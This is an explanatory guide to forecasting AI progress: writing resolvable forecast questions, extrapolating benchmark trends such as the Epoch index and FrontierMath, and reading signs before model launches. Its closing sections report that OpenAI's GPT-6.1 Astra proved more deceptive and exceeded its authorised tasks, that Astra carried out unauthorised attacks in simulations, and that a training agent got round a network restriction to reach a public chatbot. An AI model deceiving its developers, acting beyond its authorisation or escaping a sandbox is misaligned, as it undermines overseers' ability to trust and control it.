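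Another question, from AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, was whether OpenAI would report a system with a "High" risk score for persuasion by the end of the year. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its risk framework and stopped tracking persuasion, as AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains. The median respondent had given this a 40% chance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the result as "N/A", although the literal answer was No because OpenAI never reported such a score. The organisers had also expected to void a question about biological and chemical weapons after OpenAI redefined that category, but they eventually resolved it as Yes.

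Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* distinguishes between questions about what a source reports and questions about the underlying fact. If forecasters care about what OpenAI reports, the absence of a report is enough to resolve the question. If they care about how persuasive AI is, the question should name a substitute for the missing report, such as a published experiment.

A question also needs a rule for small changes to its benchmark. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed its scoring so that each level's baseline was the median player instead of the second-best, which raised scores by about half a point. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was meant to keep the original rules but couldn't, because nobody published scores under them. An earlier Manifold market, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, fixed its bar at 85% in advance, whatever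 the organisers did to the prize. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* goes further and covers disqualification, postponement and ties.

### Asking about things nobody has thought of

These precautions don't help with a capability that nobody has asked about. To reduce that risk, forecasters can spread questions over many fields, preferably with the same wording in each. For example, they could ask, for twenty kinds of professional work, whether independent judges will prefer an AI system's output to a professional's by a certain date. Such a list in 2020 would probably have included illustration, even if nobody had foreseen diffusion models. Existing surveys are narrower. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI helps people with a task.

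Spreading questions across fields takes a lot of work, because each question needs its own criteria and judges. A missing field is also easy to overlook, as happened in the 2016 survey, because a list of questions doesn't show what it leaves out.

Question-writers can instead describe the future loosely and let a panel decide later whether it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with LEAP, a panel of AI experts surveyed repeatedly over several years. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually say that each scenario fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. A panel can consider achievements that no question-writer imagined, but its members may change their standards over the years. A scenario that combines novels, software and cures for cancer may also come only partly true.

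The answers are also easy to misread. In its report, the Forecasting Research Institute first presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after critics objected, according to an update quoted with its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and another sees a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that a majority will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. The institute could have avoided this ambiguity by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will choose "rapid".

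The two methods work best together. The spread gives forecasts that are easy to score, and a panel question such as "Will most of these fifteen scientists name an AI system as the largest advance in their field since 2026?" could catch advances that the spread left out.

### A complete question

Playable worlds generated from text were among the stronger candidates in the ranking of fields. Genie 3 kept its worlds consistent for only several minutes, and the draft question below is about a system that could keep them consistent for an hour.

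| Clause | First draft |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Before January 1, 2029, will a publicly available AI system generate playable worlds from text that stay consistent for an hour? |
| System | One system that any adult in the United States could use on December 31, 2028. The forecaster on the Yes side names it by January 15, 2029. |
| Prompts | Ten descriptions of outdoor scenes, each placing five objects. A person with no stake fills in a template at random after January 15. |
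| Test | A player finds the objects, moves one, spends 60 minutes elsewhere and comes back. Each description gets one attempt. |
| Threshold | In at least seven of the ten worlds, all five objects match the description and are where the player left them. |
| Judges | Three paid raters with no stake watch the recordings, and the majority decides. |
| Harness and budget | Any setting open to all customers, but no software made for this test and no human help. The limit is $2,000 at list prices, and unfinished worlds fail. |
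| Fallback | If no system allows sessions of an hour, the answer is No. If nobody completes the test by March 31, 2029, the question is void. |

The worst loophole is that a language model could write an ordinary computer game. The program would store each object's coordinates, so the objects would stay in place indefinitely, and a system available in 2026 might already pass by producing five coloured blocks on a green plane. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" like this among the common failures. Banning written code would tie the question to one method, and forecasters rarely know which method will succeed. A better fix is to require that the raters compare each world with archived footage from Genie 3 and find it at least as realistic.

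A system could also pass by making a world so small that the objects never leave the screen. The question should therefore require all five objects to stay off screen for the whole hour.

Under the fallback, the answer could be No for a reason unrelated to the technology, such as a company limiting sessions to ten minutes to save money. The question should let the player save a world and reopen it, as long as the playing time adds up to an hour.

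The clause about naming one system is worth keeping because it stops the Yes side from testing several and counting only the best result. A system that passes each world half the time has a 17% chance of passing seven or more out of ten. With five such systems, the chance that at least one does so is 61%.

The void clause would let the losing side avoid a loss by stalling. Each side should pay half the costs in advance to an arbiter, who runs the test if they don't. Metaculus would almost certainly reject this question, because the playing alone takes at least ten hours and the site's guidelines rule out most questions that need more than about 15 minutes of staff time to resolve. The question would suit a private bet or a funded tournament.

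These clauses won't settle every dispute. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a discussion of how to resolve forecasts, proposes that clear wording should override the author's intent, but a commenter objects that people disagree about what is clear. The draft can allow for this with one more sentence: "If two of the three raters find a clause unclear, the arbiter should ask whether a player could leave this world for an hour and find it as they left it."

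## Extrapolating trends and allowing for sudden jumps

Many benchmarks have past scores, and the easiest way to forecast future scores is to extend the trend. Over the past two years, this has worked well for broad measures of AI progress and less well for single tests. Forecasters also need to allow for sudden jumps, which they have to estimate separately from the fitted curve. Nobody has years of scores for how long an AI-generated world stays consistent, so a forecast on that question would rely mostly on judgement.

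### Fitting the curve

A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%. It usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while the test is too hard for nearly every system, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. The usual formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where t is the date, m is the date at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. To fit it by hand, convert each score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which turns the S into a straight line with slope k.

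Suppose the best system scored 10% in January and 30% in July. The log-odds rose from −2.20 to −0.85, a gain of 1.35 in six months. Another gain of 1.35 would bring the log-odds to 0.50, a score of 62%, by the next January, and the same gain again would bring the score to 86% by the following July. A straight line through the raw scores would give 50% and 70% for those dates, and would eventually pass 100%.

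An index with no upper limit needs only a line, index = a + b × t, where b is the gain per year.

Both methods produce a single number, and a forecast needs a range. One way to get it is to go back to earlier dates, hide everything that came later, make the forecast the method would have made, and record the miss. If the misses are e1 to en, the typical miss is

s = √((e1² + … + en²) / n)

and the forecast plus or minus 1.64s should contain the outcome about 90% of the time, if the misses follow a bell curve. The misses must come from the same distance ahead as the new forecast, since a method that is good at three months may be poor at two years.

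### Joining many tests into one scale

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked. Two years of scores make a short trend line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by putting systems and tests on a single scale. They use the same S-curve, but with ability in place of time:

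score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test respond to capability. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

Take two tests, both with α = 2, one with difficulty 1 and the other with difficulty 3.

| Capability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
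| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% |

As capability rises from 3 to 4, scores on the easier test barely change, but scores on the harder one rise by 38 points. Scores from systems that took both tests determine how far apart the two difficulties are, so the scale can continue after the easier test saturates. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities and difficulties by fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using any dates. The capability of the leading systems still rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

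The method has two weaknesses that matter for forecasting. The newest tests have few good scores, so the fit tends to overestimate their difficulty, and dates read off the scale will probably be too late. A single number also doesn't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

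Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data. A line fitted only to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date as the least favourable they could, because OpenAI was just introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the full data, their program for detecting accelerations found that progress had nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they ran the program on simulated histories with no acceleration, it found one anyway 38% of the time, so its findings need other support. Some comes from a separate series by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, in which Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

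### The Epoch index, checked against GPT-6 Astra

The research institute Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. A copy of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* from 9 December 2025 gives the pace since early 2024 as 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. This rate can serve as a dated forecast.

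GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, 1.07 years after GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5, the forecast is 150 + 15.5 × 1.07 = 166.6, and the interval for the pace gives 164 to 169. Epoch AI scored Astra at 167.

The method is less accurate than a miss of 0.4 points suggests. The scores are less precise than that, since Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. The index also stays flat between record-setting releases, so a forecast for a month just before a big release would have been too high.

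The more serious problem is that the interval of 13 to 18 for the pace assumes that the pace stays the same. Epoch estimates that the pace before April 2024 was about 8 points a year, though its data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Someone who extended that trend in April 2024 would have been about 7 points too low a year later.

These two misses, 7 and 0.4 points, give a typical miss of 5 points. Two misses are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they give a more realistic range than the fit alone. Epoch's latest estimate of the pace is 14 points a year, so the forecast for September 2027 is 167 + 14 = 181, with a 90% range of about 173 to 189.

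### FrontierMath Tier 4

Single tests are harder to extrapolate. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist days. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the set in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version (given as 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The table shows what someone would have forecast for September 2026 at each date by fitting all the best scores available by then.

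| Date of the fit | Best score so far | Straight line | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 5% | – | – |
| October 2025 | 13% | 42% | 87% |
| November 2025 | 19% | 51% | 90% |
| January 2026 | 31% | 63% | 89% |
| March 2026 | 38% | 64% | 83% |
| May 2026 | 48% | 65% | 78% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists xAI's Grok 4 at 2%, which is one problem out of 48, and the connection failed on eight of the others. This was the only score in July 2025, so there was no curve to extrapolate, and a score that close to zero provides little information anyway.

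After that, the S-curve was much closer than the straight line at every date, but the early fits were fragile. The 13% in October comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems. With that score, the S-curve forecast 87% for September 2026. It would have forecast 40% if GPT-5 Pro had solved four problems and 96% if it had solved eight, but the 87% alone would not have shown a forecaster this sensitivity.

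The S-curve also got worse as scores came in, when more data should have improved it. The most likely reason is errors in the test. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Epoch's revision in June 2026 corrected 135 of the 350 problems in the whole FrontierMath collection and removed another twelve. Scores then rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar, which suggests that the old version had marked correct answers wrong. Such errors keep the highest possible score below 100%, and progress appears to slow as systems approach that ceiling. If the ceiling was 70%, which is only a guess for illustration, the May fit gives 90% for September instead of 78%.

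Epoch also made other changes to the test. In November 2025 it let models use ten times as much text per problem because they kept running out. The larger allowance may account for part of that month's rise to 19%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two problems and adjusted the scores of several models. Shortly before or after that, GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record to 31%, according to the news site Aigazine.

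Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for the rise. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions. But in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI didn't have. (It solved one problem partly by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about.)

Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the corrected set in June, when the May fit would have given 60%. A forecaster needs one model's scores on both versions of the set to tell how much of the difference came from the correction and how much from a better model.

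### Gaps in the record

Trend lines other than FrontierMath's also run across a change in the test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast capability from training computation but found that the public records hardly overlapped, so he audited the records instead, up to 12 August 2026.

Only seven of the 62 systems he selected had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate). None of his 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had METR measurements. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no computation estimate, including every one released in 2026. A line relating computation to time horizon would therefore be fitted to seven systems from a limited period.

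METR has also revised its set of tasks. Seven systems were tested on both versions, and Costa found that if one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. If old measurements of early systems were combined with new measurements of later ones, some of the apparent progress would therefore come from the change of test. The 95% interval for this stretching of the differences between systems runs from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems tested on both versions.

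He also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record came from METR. That share partly reflects which results he looked for, and the paper is a single-author preprint. Still, the 52 results aren't independent confirmations of a trend, because they all come from one set of tasks and share its faults.

### How smooth progress produces a sudden ability

A trend can also mislead even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If a system gets each step right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

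During training, developers usually track a quantity called loss, which here is −ln p for each step. It is zero when the system gives the right answer a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls.

| Each step right | Loss per step | All ten steps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
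| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

Most of the fall in loss happens over the first three rows, yet success on the whole task reaches only 11%. On a benchmark of twenty such tasks, a system with a 50% or 70% success rate per step would most likely score zero. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly, although the system had been improving all along. Researchers call such abilities emergent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, attributes sudden rises in measured ability to metrics that give no credit for partly correct answers. When they scored the same outputs with a metric that gives partial credit, many of the rises became smooth.

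The usual reply is that people often care about the harsh metric. A proof with one wrong step in ten isn't a proof, so for a user the jump is real even if it was predictable. Predicting it also requires knowing which smooth quantity to follow and how many steps the task has, and both may be unknown for a new ability. Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) examined published snapshots of small language models during training. Their score on a graded measure of how well they copy repeated text rose from 0.02 to 9.7 between consecutive snapshots.

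One way to measure an ability before it shows up in ordinary scores is to let a small model try each task thousands of times. If the model has a 50% chance of getting each step of a ten-step task right, one attempt at each of 100 such tasks will probably produce no successes, but 10,000 attempts will produce about ten. A forecaster can extrapolate from that success rate to larger models. In 2024, Shengding Hu, Xin Liu and colleagues used heavy sampling of this kind to predict how well a larger model would write code before they trained it.

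The other is fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training on the task. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that this makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring the size of this shift, they could sometimes predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Such forecasts are useful but don't reach very far ahead, since developers can increase computation fourfold within about a year.

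### Timing an ability from inside a training run

In his main experiment, Howe tried to predict when a model would develop induction within a single training run. Induction means that a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B the next time it sees A. Earlier research had found that models first develop a component that looks back at the previous token, and then use it for induction. Howe tested whether the appearance of this component predicts when induction appears. He recorded his predictions in his own public code repository before collecting the data.

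He trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random starting values. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The earlier component predicted almost exactly the order in which the runs developed induction, and it appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the run. The best possible rule based on loss predicted this order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already happening.

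Another 15 models served as controls. They couldn't learn induction because their data contained no repetition or they had too few layers, and none of them triggered a false alarm. Howe then tested his rule on new runs without changing it further. The forecast interval contained the event in 10 of 10 cases with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

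He also built a language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself. In that language, the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs where the model couldn't learn induction. Requiring an early behavioural sign at the same time removed them. When he changed the learning rate or the amount of data per step, the warning no longer came a fixed 975 steps before the event, but across 80 runs it came about 84% of the way there. A forecast based on that fraction was right in all 5 new runs.

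This work is careful, but it covers only one ability, in two-layer models that one graphics card could train. Even without the warning, a forecaster who guessed the middle of the range, 6,525 steps, would have been off by at most 875 steps. The method also requires knowing which earlier component to look for, and nobody has identified one for most of the abilities that people worry about. A frontier developer trains its largest model only once and has no blocked copies for measuring false alarms.

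Outsiders have even less to work with, since developers rarely publish snapshots of their leading models. Howe couldn't test his method on the first five published collections he examined, because they had the same settings and their models all acquired induction at about the same point. But outsiders can still look for gradual improvement that an all-or-nothing score hides. Developers often sell smaller models from the same family, and anyone can run those many times on the same task, count partly correct answers, and record which step fails. With open-weight models, they can also try fine-tuning. If the best public system gets 80% of the steps right on a ten-step task, its low overall score is a poor reason to expect a long wait for a system that can complete the task.

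### How often trends break

A forecaster needs a base rate to allow for breaks that nobody can see coming. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in 38 technological trends, including ship size, bridge spans and explosives. For each new record, the group calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years ahead, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to be obvious. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram.

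| Measure | Large, robust jumps |
| --- | --- |
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| Average per trend per year | 0.1% |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% |
| Share of total progress | 14% |

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to upper limits than to averages for technology in general.

The two middle rows give very different forecasts. At 0.1% a year, a forecaster can nearly ignore jumps, but some of these trends cover centuries in which little happened, which lowers the yearly rate. If an AI index gets five new records a year and each has a 1.4% chance of being a jump, the chance of at least one jump that year is 1 − 0.986⁵, or 7%. The rate per data point seems the better guide in a field that moves this fast.

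Neither rate fits AI very well, because a field can produce many surprises and still look smooth by this definition. At 14 points a year, a 100-year jump on Epoch's index would be 1,400 points, while the total gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is about 41. AlphaFold 2 was one contest ahead of AlQuraishi's trend line, which wouldn't have counted as even a ten-year jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports no substantial jump in either of the AI trends it covers, which are chess ratings and image recognition, including the 2012 ImageNet result.

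Smaller breaks, such as changes in the pace of progress, are more relevant. Epoch's index begins in December 2021 and has had one clear change of pace in nearly five years, a rate of about 20% a year. Because this estimate rests on a single event, the true rate could easily be 5% or 40%.

Adding the chance of a break takes one line of arithmetic. If q is the chance of a break,

P(event) = (1 − q) × P(event if the trend holds) + q × P(event if it breaks)

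Suppose we want to forecast whether Epoch's index will reach 188 by September 2027. If the trend holds, the forecast is 181, and a standard deviation of 3 points seems reasonable for measurement error and uncertainty about the pace. The chance of reaching 188 is then 1%. If the pace doubles halfway through the year, the forecast becomes 167 + 7 + 14 = 188, and the chance rises to 50%.

| Chance of a break | Where it comes from | Chance of reaching 188 | Surprise if it happens |
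| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | AI Impacts, per year | 1.0% | 6.6 bits |
| 7% | AI Impacts, per data point | 4.4% | 4.5 bits |
| 20% | One change of pace on the index | 10.8% | 3.2 bits |

The choice of base rate changes the answer tenfold, far more than any refinement of the curve would. The wider range calculated earlier, with a typical miss of 5 points, gives 8% directly. That range already includes the April 2024 miss, so a forecaster who also adds q would count the same break twice.

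Grace found two patterns that can improve on a flat rate. One is that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and 14 of those changes coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to the old trend.

The second pattern explains some jumps completely. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic while aeroplanes got faster for years, because no plane could fly that far. When planes' range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. The trend in record speeds had included only ships until then, but someone plotting the speed and range of planes could have seen the jump coming. Similarly, the best chance of anticipating AlphaFold 2 was to look at the end-to-end prototypes that were still losing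 at CASP.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Informed people still disagree about how much to trust trend lines. In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length. Christiano expected most measures of AI progress to roughly follow their existing trends, with few shocks. Yudkowsky thought trends might hold or break, and that straight lines look convincing mainly because people pick the graph after they know what happened.

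Christiano objected that he couldn't test a view like that unless Yudkowsky gave probabilities. They eventually found that they disagreed about whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, and suspected that the field was missing one key idea, which someone might already have published. Christiano first said 4%, then looked through ten years of past Olympiad problems, found them easier for a machine than he had expected, and moved to 8%.

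The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Christiano's surprise was 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky's was at most 2.6. Both had thought the result unlikely, and a difference of one bit is weak evidence about whose general view is better. The result also isn't a clean test of extrapolation, because Christiano had said there was too little data on theorem-proving to draw a useful trend line.

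Epoch's index is better evidence for Christiano, since it has risen steadily for two years, though only after its pace nearly doubled. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores went from 5% to 98% while the index climbed at its usual rate, because systems that improve steadily overall can improve very quickly on a single test. Extrapolating the trend, as Christiano does, is therefore a good default for forecasting an index, but a forecast about one named task should leave more room for the surprises that Yudkowsky expects.

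Christiano also suggested how to settle the argument. Suppose he gives each of a set of independent, startling events a 5% chance and Yudkowsky gives each a 20% chance. If none of five events happens, that result was 2.4 times as probable under Christiano's forecast. If exactly one happens, that result was twice as probable under Yudkowsky's. Neither result would convince anyone, but with twenty events, none happening would be 31 times as probable under Christiano's forecast, and exactly four happening would be 16 times as probable under Yudkowsky's.

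## Reading the signs that come before an announcement

A trend line can suggest how capable the best AI system will be next September, but not which company will announce it or in which week. To predict those details, forecasters look for signs of the system itself. A sign's lead time is how long before the announcement it becomes visible, which can be years for a data centre or hours for a bet on a prediction market. If no notable system follows by a set deadline, the sign was a false alarm. People remember hits much better than false alarms, so a forecaster needs to record both.

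### Years ahead: data centres, chips and spending

A large data centre is hard to hide. The builder needs permits and a power supply, listed companies report their capital spending every quarter, and satellite pictures show the cooling equipment. Anyone who knows the number of chips can estimate the largest training run the site allows. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10^15 operations per second, so 100,000 of them, busy 40% of the time, would do about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is roughly 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.

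This method clearly worked for Elon Musk's company xAI. Its plan for a computing centre in Memphis became public in June 2024, and by September the site had 100,000 H100s. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which it had trained there. The lead time was eight months, which is short for this kind of sign, because xAI moved into an existing factory instead of constructing a new building.

Meta's chip buildup was a misleading sign, at least for its largest model. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models and previewed a much bigger one, Behemoth, which it then postponed and hadn't released by the end of 2025.

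Even when the hardware and the model both arrive, a forecaster may learn little about one from the other. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February. OpenAI had apparently found that it could gain more by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning than by training another very large one. A forecaster who expected each new model to use more computation than the last would have been wrong about GPT-5, even though OpenAI's spending was rising throughout. Much of that spending goes to experiments and running models for customers. AlphaFold 2's training run was so small that it would not have shown up in spending figures at all.

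A company's hardware therefore sets a rough upper limit on the size of its training runs. Forecasters can use this limit to rule out some possibilities, such as a record-sized model from a company with few chips, and to decide which companies to watch.

### Months ahead: papers, people and data

Signs from this period come closer to showing what a developer is trying to build. The table gives one hit and one false alarm for each sign.

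| Sign | Where to look | Hit | False alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype paper | Preprint sites and conference programmes | GLIDE in December 2021, then DALL-E 2 in April 2022 | Google's image generator Parti, published in June 2022 and never released |
| Open replication | Code and model repositories | A public dataset of 400 million captioned pictures in August 2021, then Stable Diffusion a year later | EleutherAI's 2020 plan to reproduce GPT-3, which by February 2022 had produced a model about a ninth of the size |
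| Contest entrant | Organisers' lists, where they publish them | DeepMind at CASP in 2018, then AlphaFold 2 in 2020 | An expected Alphabet entry at the 2022 contest |
| Hiring | Job adverts, researchers' own pages and news reports | William Peebles, co-author of a paper on a new kind of diffusion model, joined OpenAI in 2023, and its video generator Sora followed in February 2024 | Meta's recruitment of star researchers in mid-2025, with no new flagship model by the end of the year |
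| Data licence | Press releases and annual reports | Shutterstock's 2021 licence to OpenAI, then DALL-E 2 | News Corp's licence to OpenAI in May 2024, whose visible result was better search answers |

Prototype papers are the most informative of these signs because they contain measurements, as the GLIDE paper did, while a job advert only shows that a company wants to work on something. But a developer can publish a good paper and then decide against a product, as Google did with Parti.

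The Shutterstock licence dates from the year before DALL-E 2, but the companies described it publicly only in October 2022, six months after the system appeared. Outsiders therefore could not have used it to anticipate DALL-E 2. When reviewing old cases, it is easy to mistake such a sign for advance warning, and recording the date on which the public could have seen it avoids this error.

An open replication shows that people outside the original company understand the method. It's good evidence that several groups will soon have similar systems, but weak evidence about what the original company will do next. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, understood GPT-3 well enough to replicate it but lacked the computing power, so a forecaster should also check whether such groups have enough hardware.

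### Weeks ahead: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 gave the public nearly four weeks' warning. On 7 August the company published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which explains that staff had concluded the night before that they couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in an upcoming model. Critical is the top level in the company's risk rules. A model reaches it if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

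The timing of that statement makes sense under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out those rules. For a model rated High, the level below Critical, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deployment. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI therefore has to act earlier when a model might be rated Critical, and in this case it also told the public.

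When Axios published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), many readers would have taken the news as a reason to expect a later launch. The headline began with the delay, and OpenAI had paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release the model.

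The more useful statement came on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and promised to make Astra available "soon". OpenAI declined to be more specific, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But OpenAI had also written that Astra's safeguards now reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, which is the condition in its framework. Someone who had read the framework would have known that the main announced obstacle was gone. Two days later, OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to include paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

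OpenAI had given similar warnings before. In June 2025 it described its preparations for models at the High level in biology, and 29 days later it launched ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated that way. On 23 January 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would soon reach High in cybersecurity, according to CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2 Codex transforms defensive security* (2026). GPT-5.3-Codex followed 13 days later. Astra came 27 days after its own warning. All three warnings led to a launch within a month, which is a good record, but three cases from one company can't show how the next warning will turn out. A company that finds a serious problem after its warning might hold the model back for months.

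These statements also described the model's capabilities, which is unusual so close to a launch. *Path to Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A reader on 1 September could therefore be confident that Astra was a big advance in cybersecurity. They would have learned much less about its mathematics or its ability to operate ordinary software, which OpenAI advertised at the launch.

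### Outside tests and limited access

Developers often give a model to government testers before release, so news of such tests is another sign that a launch is near, though testing can also delay the launch. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models for weeks in the summer of 2026 after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity. Late on Tuesday 7 July, the company gave only two days' notice that the models would arrive on Thursday.

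Outside test results tend to arrive too late to help predict a launch date. On 7 August OpenAI said that government agencies and safety organisations would test Astra, but the UK's AI Security Institute published its results in late September, after the release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it never tried to attack off-limits targets in a test where Sol did so 56% of the time. The two tests measured different things, so both results may be right, but anyone relying only on OpenAI's figures would have missed the institute's finding.

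Limited access comes next, when only a few customers can use a model. For Astra, OpenAI promised wider access within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. A restricted release may not lead quickly to a general one. DALL-E 2 had a waiting list from April 2022 until late September, so a forecast that anyone could use it within a month of the announcement would have been wrong, even though the system already worked.

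### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled

By 1 September there were also signs of a successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* mentions that on 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run, one of several it had held back for future versions of the model. The company also had a developer conference on 29 September, and it had announced products at that event before. A forecaster could reasonably have expected a better Astra by the end of October.

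OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but abandoned the launch on 28 September, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint reports that the model gave up less easily on difficult tasks, which suggests that OpenAI had made it more persistent but somewhat less obedient. It also did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't identify, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*.

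One sign had pointed the other way. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, had got round a network restriction five days earlier and reached a public chatbot. The company then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had more safeguards. The agent wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, but the general pause made any launch in the following weeks less likely. A forecaster who tracks only signs that a launch is near would have left the pause out.

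The sign was accurate about OpenAI's plans, but it should count as a false alarm because the release was cancelled, and a forecast is about whether the event happens. If forecasters leave out every case where plans later changed, they'll overestimate how often such signs are followed by a release.

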